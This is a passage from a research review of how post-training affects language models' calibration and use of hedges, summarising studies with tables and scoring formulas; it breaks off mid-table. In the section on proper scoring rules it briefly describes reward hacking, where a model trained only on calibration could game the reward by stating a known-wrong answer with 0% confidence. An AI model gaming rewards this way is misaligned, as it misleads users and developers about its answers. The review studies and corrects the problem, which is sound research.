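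The reduction was 35% after eight passes but only 2% after one. Developers usually run DPO for just a few passes, so the cap mainly protects against unusually long training. Calibration still got worse with the cap, as ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for ordinary DPO.

A cap of 3.8 is also loose. If β is 0.1, a margin that size allows the odds between two answers to change by a factor of *e*³⁸, or about 32 quadrillion. The experiment started from a model already tuned as an assistant, so it doesn't show whether a cap could have preserved the base model's calibration.

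### Confidence during reasoning

For models that reason at length, the training method also affects when confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, the second by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers, and the third by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

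Li and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the probabilities were on the most likely next token. They measured this before the model began to reason and tested whether it predicted success on the problem. Then they sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a simple majority vote among all of them with a vote among only the most confident 10%. The table averages the results over four sets of problems.

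| Version | AUC of confidence before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement-learning version's confidence was the least useful of any version's before it attempted a problem, but the most useful afterwards. Its AUC of 0.32 beforehand means that it tended to be more confident about problems it went on to fail than about those it solved. Once it had committed to an approach, its confidence better distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, so selecting the solutions it was most confident in raised accuracy by more than five points.

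The distilled version showed the reverse. Its early confidence was the best guide to difficulty, but later in the reasoning it became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. The SFT version kept a steady confidence gap between right and wrong solutions throughout the reasoning, so its confidence was useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On one set of competition problems, this early stopping raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using 30% of the tokens.

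Li and colleagues also tried using confidence from only part of each solution. Measuring it over the last 40% raised the reinforcement-learning version's best average to 63.5%. For the distilled version, using the first 60% worked better than using the whole solution but still scored below a majority vote. The researchers chose these intervals using one of the four test sets, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

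These tests measure whether confidence ranks right solutions above wrong ones, not whether solutions given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also start from an assistant instead of a base model. The very low AUC before reasoning may simply be because the first token of a long solution often begins a stock phrase. Even so, a hedge based on confidence at the start of an answer could mislead in one model and be useful in another.

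### Confidence in the model's own answers

Another way to measure confidence is to show a model an answer and ask whether it is right. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of the reply "true", a measure they called P(True). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models by this measure too. The smaller Gemma model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.65 with the chat template.

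They then tested whether the model's confidence in an answer depended on who appeared to have given it, by placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On MMLU, confidence was higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "high". GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

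The researchers suggest that an answer's appearance in the assistant's turn is evidence for that answer, because a model that preferred another would have written that one. This reasoning is partly sound in ordinary use but not in the experiment, where the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including those the model would never have chosen. The prompts for stated percentages also used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, which may have contributed to the difference.

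Moving the answer to the user's turn is therefore a simple way to get a less overconfident estimate, but it doesn't remove the overconfidence entirely. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's.

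The study shows that an assistant's confidence in a fact can depend on where the fact appears in the conversation. It doesn't show that post-training created this bias, because the researchers didn't run the comparison on base models.

### Borrowing the base model's calibration

If the base model is well calibrated, developers can use it to correct the tuned model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM Is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a temperature that brings the tuned model's confidence into line with the base model's. Unlike ordinary temperature correction, this doesn't require questions with known answers.

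They use only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. Suppose that, after post-training, the assistant correctly chooses Yamoussoukro as the capital of Côte d'Ivoire, while the base model still chooses Abidjan. The base model's confidence is then a poor guide to how often the assistant is right, and adjusting the assistant's confidence to match it would make the assistant underconfident. When both models choose Yamoussoukro, it makes more sense to adjust the assistant's confidence from 98% to the base model's 70%.

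The method needs access to the base model, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their current assistants, though the companies could apply it themselves. Like any correction that uses one temperature for all questions, it can reduce the assistant's average confidence to the right level, but it can't change which answer the model rates most likely, even when that answer is wrong.

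## Do the hedges of a tuned model still track its uncertainty?

The hedges of tuned models track their uncertainty only loosely. Assistants are wrong more often when they hedge, but most of their wrong answers contain no hedge, and the strength of a hedge is a poor guide to how much the model's answers vary across repeated samples. It is less clear that post-training causes this mismatch, because few researchers have run the same tests on base models.

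### Two tests that can disagree

A model's hedges can match its errors without matching its internal confidence, or match its confidence without matching its errors. Suppose assistants A and B give the same 100 answers to questions about popular misconceptions. A hedges whenever its repeated samples disagree, so it doesn't hedge on a misconception that it repeats in every sample. B hedges whenever its answer is wrong, even if its samples all agree.

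| Type of answer | Answers | Hedged by A | Hedged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree, answer right | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples agree, answer wrong | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Samples disagree, answer right | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Samples disagree, answer wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Model A's hedges match its internal confidence perfectly, but they mislead a reader who takes them as warnings. Only 33% of its hedged answers are wrong (10 of 30), compared with 43% of its unhedged ones (30 of 70). Model B hedges every wrong answer and no correct one, but its hedges don't reflect whether its samples agree. It hedges 43% of the answers on which they agree and only 33% of those on which they disagree.

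The example is extreme because so many of the wrong answers are consistent. On ordinary questions, samples usually disagree more when the answer is wrong, so a model that passed one test would tend to do fairly well on the other.

### Hedges and wrong answers

In the multiple-choice experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 32% of hedged answers and 53% of boosted ones were right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The markers therefore carried some information, but nearly half of the boosted answers were wrong.

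Hedges were also absent from most of the wrong answers. Boosters appeared in 20% of the assistants' answers and hedges in 14%, and 17% of all wrong answers contained a booster. Together with the accuracy figures, these numbers imply that about 55% of all the answers were wrong, and that about 17% of the wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 10% of the right ones.

We can turn these shares into an AUC. Given one right and one wrong answer, we take the hedged one to be wrong, and guess if both or neither has a hedge:

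$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}}{2} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.17 - 0.10}{2} \approx 0.54$$

Here *h*<sub>wrong</sub> and *h*<sub>right</sub> are the shares of wrong and right answers that contain a hedge. The result is barely better than guessing, although hedged answers were much less accurate than boosted ones. It is a rough estimate from averages over nine assistants and many prompts, and most of the prompts asked for a marker.

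### The same test before and after RLHF

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, made a rare paired comparison of Llama 2 base models and the versions Meta had trained with RLHF. They used an existing list to count the hedge words in each answer, and checked whether wrong answers contained more of them. They didn't ask the models to express uncertainty.

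They also measured semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and rises as the model's probability spreads over more groups. The table shows the AUC for how well each measure separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Questions | Hedge words, base | Hedge words, RLHF | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
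| SciQA (science) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, hedge words were a poor guide to errors both before and after RLHF, though its effect varied by dataset. On CoQA, the RLHF version used slightly more hedge words in its right answers than in its wrong ones, while on StrategyQA its hedges became more informative. In both versions, variation among sampled answers was a much better guide to errors on the first three sets. RLHF made the answers less varied, but they still varied more when the model was wrong, and much of that uncertainty did not appear in the wording.

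The marking method may have made hedges look worse than they were. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, so "either Yamoussoukro or Abidjan" would count as right for the capital of Côte d'Ivoire. Automatic marking gave nearly the same accuracy as human marking on a sample of TriviaQA answers (85% against 87.5%), but it was less reliable on SciQA (65% against 77%).

### Questions that nobody can answer

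Hedge words did much better at marking unanswerable questions, such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. Tomani and colleagues took these questions from SelfAware, a dataset that pairs unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones. The table gives the average number of hedge words per answer.

| Questions | Base | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 4.41 | 4.79 |
| Answerable, but answered wrongly | 1.75 | 1.92 |

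The RLHF version averaged 1.67 hedge words across all answerable questions, counting both right and wrong answers. That is only slightly below its average for wrong answers, so it hedged nearly as much when it was right.

RLHF raised both averages in the table by about a tenth. Both the base and RLHF versions used about two and a half times as many hedge words on unanswerable questions as on questions they answered wrongly, so most of the contrast was already there in the base model. But the AUC for telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and the RLHF version used a wider variety of hedges on unanswerable questions.

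These counts are per answer and aren't adjusted for length, so they don't show whether RLHF made the model sound more or less cautious overall.

A filter that counts hedge words could catch about half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly rejecting 10% of the answerable ones. Semantic entropy separated the two kinds of question less well here, with an AUC of 0.60 in both versions. A model might respond to the question about Einstein with much the same cautious remark every time, and its samples would then agree, giving low entropy.

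A model can often detect from a question's wording that nobody could answer it, but the wording doesn't show whether the model can recall a particular capital. This fits the earlier observation that models learn to be cautious about a type of question more easily than about gaps in their own knowledge. A model can therefore hedge in sensible places without tracking its uncertainty about individual facts.

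### Scoring hedges against internal confidence

To test hedges against the model's own confidence, Yona and colleagues score each claim in an answer for decisiveness. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from how the answer puts it. They then compare the decisiveness of each claim with the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement among samples:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

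*F* is the faithfulness of the answer, *N* is the number of claims in it, and *A*ₙ is one of those claims. An example answer is "The capital is Yamoussoukro, and I think it became the capital in 1983."

| Claim | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Yamoussoukro | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| It became the capital in 1983 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With these invented values, the average gap is 0.2 and the faithfulness is 0.8. If the answer began "The capital is probably Yamoussoukro", and readers took that wording to mean 70% confidence, the first gap would be zero and faithfulness would rise to 0.95.

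A simple average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is usually confident. A model whose internal confidence averaged 0.9 would score 0.9 by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and give each bin equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

In their tests on two sets of factual questions, three Gemini models and two GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. None of the models hedged, even when their sampled answers to a question differed. When the models were instructed to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70. Adding examples of well-placed hedges raised GPT-4's score on the same questions to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly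 of historical interest.

The scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer, so an assistant that said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would get no credit for it.

### A hedge on everything can score well

The baseline of 0.5 is easy to beat without tracking anything. Suppose a model uses the same wording for every claim, with a decisiveness of *d*. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its score is:

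$$S(d) = 1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Nearly certain | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Fairly sure | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Moderate wording is never very far from any level of confidence, whereas wording that expresses certainty is far off when confidence is low. A model that began every answer with the same moderate hedge could therefore score between 0.7 and 0.75, although a reader would learn nothing from its hedges. Yona and colleagues give the same baseline of 0.5 for a random level of decisiveness, but levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 would average about 0.67.

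Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore also require checking whether decisiveness rises with confidence. The team plotted the two for some of its best results and found only a weak correlation. The models had added hedges, but often to high-confidence answers.

### What better prompts achieve

A larger study, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, including mathematics, science and common sense. Its method of scoring decisiveness agreed more closely with people's ratings. On 300 short answers with added hedges, its scores correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of those hedges, compared with 0.21 for the earlier team's method.

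The broad result was the same. Without an instruction about uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often sounded certain when their sampled answers disagreed. Asking for hedges helped, but the wording of the request made little consistent difference.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. The most effective of these said the model was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. The researchers also tried the hedging examples without the claim about self-awareness. The table shows scores on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things. Where GPT-4o's and Claude's prompts gave different results, it shows both.

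| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63, 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.74 |

For most models, the hedging examples accounted for more than half of the gain. Telling a model that it can sense its uncertainty added a smaller but fairly consistent improvement. Accuracy stayed about the same, and people preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

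But none of these scores exceeds 0.75, the most that a model could get by using one moderate hedge throughout. The models may still have matched some hedges to their confidence and misplaced others, so the scores don't prove that they hedged indiscriminately. The human preference doesn't show whether the hedges matched the models' confidence either, since people can prefer a more careful tone for reasons unrelated to the model's samples.

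Liu and colleagues also tested methods designed to match confidence to accuracy. One method, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering, lowered GPT-4o-Mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. They conclude that developers may need to address accuracy and faithfulness separately, as with assistants A and B.

Some of the low scores are hard to interpret, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 on one dataset without an uncertainty prompt. Taken literally, this would mean that every claim was either stated with certainty and contradicted by every sample, or the reverse. The calculation may have distorted such scores by how it handles confidence levels with few or no answers, and small differences between models deserve little weight.

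### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

The faithfulness score assumes that models use hedges the way readers understand them. A model could use "perhaps" whenever its samples agreed 90% of the time, which would confuse a new reader but could still be useful to someone who had learned the habit. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use each hedge for a consistent level of confidence, even if readers would interpret it differently.

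The study gave each marker a value, the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it used that marker. If "perhaps" appeared in four sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, its value would be 0.8, though the study required at least ten appearances. It also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker. It used these values to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, first on questions from the same dataset and then on questions from other datasets.

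The table shows the average errors for four of the 13 models. The last column is the standard deviation of the markers' values divided by their mean, so a low figure means different markers stood for nearly the same confidence.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread of marker values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
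| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A marker's meaning was fairly stable within one dataset but less so across datasets. An average error of 0.26 is enough to mistake 90% confidence for 64%. A reader who had learned what "probably" meant in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could not safely assume it meant the same in its answers to another.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's low errors are less impressive than they look, because its markers hardly differed in the confidence they expressed. If their values averaged 0.8, a spread of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of about 0.06. With so little variation, one can predict the model's confidence quite well without knowing which marker it used.

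Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but this consistency came largely from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It didn't fall for every model; for the small Qwen3-1.7B, it stayed at about 0.78. So for many models, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence is hedged than from which hedge it uses.

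The values also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. For example, "probably" might stand for 90% confidence on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The phrase would then have no fixed level of confidence, and its value would depend heavily on the other questions in the dataset.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a system prompt like those in *MetaFaith*. The prompt reduced the spread of marker values in all four models they tested, from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt that brings the average strength of a model's wording closer to its confidence can therefore also make individual hedges harder to tell apart. One would expect this if some of the gain in faithfulness came from hedging more evenly.

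### Asking for a number instead

If hedges are unreliable, a user can ask the assistant how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of RLHF-trained assistants was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. This suggested that a model might still be able to report its uncertainty after post-training had distorted its probabilities.

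Later work doesn't support this as a general rule. Liu and colleagues say the evidence conflicts on whether stated confidence improves on token probabilities, and they cite another study in which stated confidence clustered in a narrow range. In the experiments described earlier, both Leng and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated confidence was far too high.

The original finding also shows only that a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities. RLHF can badly damage the calibration of those probabilities, so improving on them is a modest achievement. And a model that gives a sensible number when asked may still leave the doubt out of an ordinary answer, where most readers would need it.

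### Familiar names and missing facts

Some internal information about whether a model can answer correctly remains after post-training, even when the model's wording doesn't reflect it. The probes in the previous section could partly separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, and Tomani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models internally represent whether a question is answerable.

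*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into features that are easier to interpret. Some features responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others to unfamiliar names. The researchers found these features in the base model, but strengthening them in the chat version could make it decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. This suggests that post-training used a signal already present in the base model.

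Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them, and the model answers. They can do so even when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact, in which case it may make something up.

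Recognising a name is a crude proxy for knowing the answer. An assistant trained on a lot of text about Côte d'Ivoire would recognise the country, and this could switch off its default to decline even if it couldn't decide whether the capital is Yamoussoukro or Abidjan. The mechanism is also closer to a switch between answering and declining than to a graded scale. It might help explain why a model says "I don't know" about an invented person but gives a wrong date for a real one without a hedge, though neither study tested words like "probably".

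### Did post-training weaken the link?

Most of the studies above tested only tuned models. They show that assistants' hedges track uncertainty poorly, but not that post-training caused this. Liu and Cohan state that all their main experiments used RLHF-trained models and that the effect of the training stage remains to be studied.

*MetaFaith* includes two base models and several checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, which AllenAI built from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average faithfulness over the ten datasets, first without an instruction about uncertainty and then with whichever prompt worked best on each dataset. The last column is the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average internal confidence.

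| Model | No instruction | Best prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that base models are less faithful than tuned ones and that Tülu 3 improves from stage to stage. The scores only partly support this. Without an instruction to hedge, both Instruct models score just above the 0.5 that a model would get by always sounding certain, so they could have overtaken their base models by dropping hedges, including useful ones. Tülu 3 improves only with the best prompt, by 0.03 from SFT to RLVR, and its score falls slightly without an instruction. A model that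 follows instructions better will also gain more from being told to hedge, whether or not it can identify which answers need hedges.

The correlations suggest the opposite, at least for Llama. The base model's wording was clearly more decisive when its internal confidence was higher. This link was weaker after Tülu 3's SFT stage and had disappeared after DPO. Neither the small positive correlation after RLVR nor the correlation for Meta's own Instruct version is statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the most direct sign in these studies that post-training can break the link between hedges and uncertainty.

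This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlations compare averages over whole sets of questions and don't show whether the base model hedged the particular answers it was uncertain about. Some sets may have been confusing enough to make the base model's answers both less consistent and less decisive, even if its hedges didn't track its uncertainty. The pattern also doesn't appear in Qwen, whose base model showed no clear correlation. Computing the correlation over individual answers, at each Tülu 3 checkpoint and with several prompts, would show whether the base model's hedges carried information about its uncertainty that later training removed.

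## Can post-training be changed so that hedges become informative?

Researchers have made models' hedges more informative by changing the example answers or the reward used in post-training, usually with little loss of accuracy. Post-training therefore does not have to produce an assertive tone. These experiments are weaker evidence about what caused that tone, because a new training signal can change it without reversing whatever produced it.

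### Hedges from the model's own disagreement

A hedged SFT example helps only if the model really is unsure of the answer, and a human writer can't see that. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by taking both the answers and the doubt from the model. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), starts from a finished assistant and has five steps:

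1. Sample ten answers to a question, without altering the model's probabilities.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Convert that share into a hedge, using a table based on how people interpret such phrases.
4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the assistant on all the rewritten answers.

Suppose the assistant names Yamoussoukro as the capital of Côte d'Ivoire seven times and Abidjan three times.

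| Answer | Times sampled | Agreement with the other nine | Training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamoussoukro | 7 | 6/9 = 0.67 | "It is likely that the capital is Yamoussoukro." |
| Abidjan | 3 | 2/9 = 0.22 | "It is unlikely that the capital is Abidjan." |

Making the examples doesn't require knowing the right answer. Seven of the ten still name Yamoussoukro, so a model that imitated them perfectly would give each answer with its original probability and change only the wording.

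Eikema and colleagues built their training data from 5,654 PopQA questions and tested three assistants on other PopQA questions. The table shows faithfulness on the scale from the last section, where a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, hedge worked into the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
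| FUT, hedge added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

All three assistants had already been through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Their sampled answers still showed uncertainty that their wording left out, and a short round of fine-tuning was enough to get the models to express it. Only the two OLMo 2 scores in the third row exceed 0.75, the highest score a model could get by using the same moderate hedge throughout. But the FUT version of OLMo 2 13B used the whole range of hedges, so its score can't have come from repeating one hedge.

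The skill carried over to other trivia datasets. OLMo 2 13B's score rose from 0.53 on both to 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on PopQA, 3.3 on Natural Questions and 0.4 on TriviaQA.

More than half of this model's PopQA answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is impossible that the capital is Abidjan." A reader would take that as a confident denial, but it means only that the model's other samples named other cities. The grading counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name, even when the answer called that name impossible. The hedging phrases are easy to replace, and a list running from "highly improbable" to "definite" gave a slightly higher score of 0.80.

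FUT also made about a tenth of the answers less faithful. The largest drops were on questions where the model was highly confident, because it now sounded less sure than it was.

Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that FUT doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. Correcting this requires a training signal that depends on whether the answer is right.

### The size of the penalty

In his 2023 Berkeley talk, Schulman proposed such a signal, a reward that ranks an unhedged correct answer highest and an unhedged wrong answer lowest. The table shows the full ranking, with two invented sets of points.

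| Outcome | Points, version A | Points, version B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 4 | 4 |
| Hedged and right | 3 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −2 | −4 |
| Plain and wrong | −5 | −5 |

Under version A, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns an average of 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 5 points if stated plainly and 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 points if hedged.

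| Chance of being right | Plain | Hedged | "I don't know" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0 | Plain |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | Hedged |
| 30% | −2.3 | −0.5 | 0 | "I don't know" |

Under version A, a model should abstain below 40%, hedge between 40% and 75%, and make a plain statement above 75%.

Version B puts the outcomes in the same order, but a model trained on it would never hedge. A hedged answer averages 7*p* − 4 points, which is higher than the average for a plain answer only when *p* is below 50%. In that range both averages are negative, so the model scores better by saying "I don't know". Whether hedging is worthwhile therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

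This is a problem for ordinary reward models. The Decoder, reporting on the talk, noted that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently raters choose one over the other. If nearly all raters prefer a plain answer to a hedged one, the gap will be large even if they prefer it only slightly.

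### A reward for honest numbers

A reward with a single hedge can only divide confidence into a few ranges. A proper scoring rule covers every level, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build one into reinforcement learning. Their model reasons, answers, discusses how uncertain it is and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. It earns this reward:

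$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward. The second is a penalty called the Brier score, which grows with the distance between the stated confidence and the result. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The subtracted term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model maximises its reward for any given answer by stating its confidence honestly. This was not true of Leng and colleagues' PPO-C. The reward is then *p*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to choose a worse answer to be better calibrated. The table shows this for a model with a 70% chance of being right if it answers Yamoussoukro and a 30% chance if it answers Abidjan.

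| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yamoussoukro | 100% | 0.40 |
| Yamoussoukro | 70% | 0.49 |
| Yamoussoukro | 50% | 0.45 |
| Abidjan | 30% | 0.09 |
| Paris | 0% | 0.00 |

Without the first term, the last row would score highest. A model that answered "Paris" with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated and receive no penalty, while the honest answer about Yamoussoukro would lose 0.21 points on average. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, let models exploit this.

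The squared penalty also matters, because with a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would again score higher by giving an answer it knew to be wrong.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They compared their method with ordinary RLVR on new questions of this kind and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

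| Measure | Base model | RLVR | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, same kind of question | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC, same kind of question | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC, other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary RLVR, accuracy and ECE on the first kind of question add up to 100%, which suggests that the model's stated confidence was almost always 100%. Its AUC of 0.50 is consistent with this. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

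The ECE of 0.03 makes the trained model look better informed than it is. A model that always stated 62% confidence would also have almost no calibration error, and its average Brier penalty would be 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, which suggests it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, accuracy on mathematics was again about the same with the combined reward (72.7%) and RLVR (72.9%), but ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with RLVR. On other subjects, the combined reward gave an ECE of 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Starting with a short round of SFT on written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

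The reward mattered more than the written discussion of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to write such a discussion lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward still had an ECE of just 0.09 when told to skip the discussion, and its answers were less than half as long.

This is good evidence that automatic checks don't have to produce overconfidence, because the base model, questions and training algorithm were the same and only the reward and the requested output changed. But it covers only confidence stated as a number, not the wording of ordinary answers.

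### Metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a faithful confidence score to each sentence it writes. The reward depends mainly on how closely these scores match the agreement among the model's samples, with further terms for accuracy, calibration and format. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The researchers then turn the confidence scores into words.

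"Metacognitive" refers to an extra step in which the model predicts how faithful its own scores are. Let *F* be the share of sentences whose scores are close to the sampled agreement, and *F̂* the model's prediction of that share. The quality of the prediction is:

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

When an answer's faithfulness is above the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + *Z*. For example, if three of four scores are faithful, *F* is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 gets a multiplier of 2, and one that predicts 0.25 gets 1.75.

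The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten sets, including mathematics and science. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrote the numbers as hedges. The table gives average faithfulness, followed by accuracy. Faithfulness is on a revised scale that isn't comparable with the FUT results above. "Ordinary RL" uses the same rewards without the multiplier.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
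|---|---|---|
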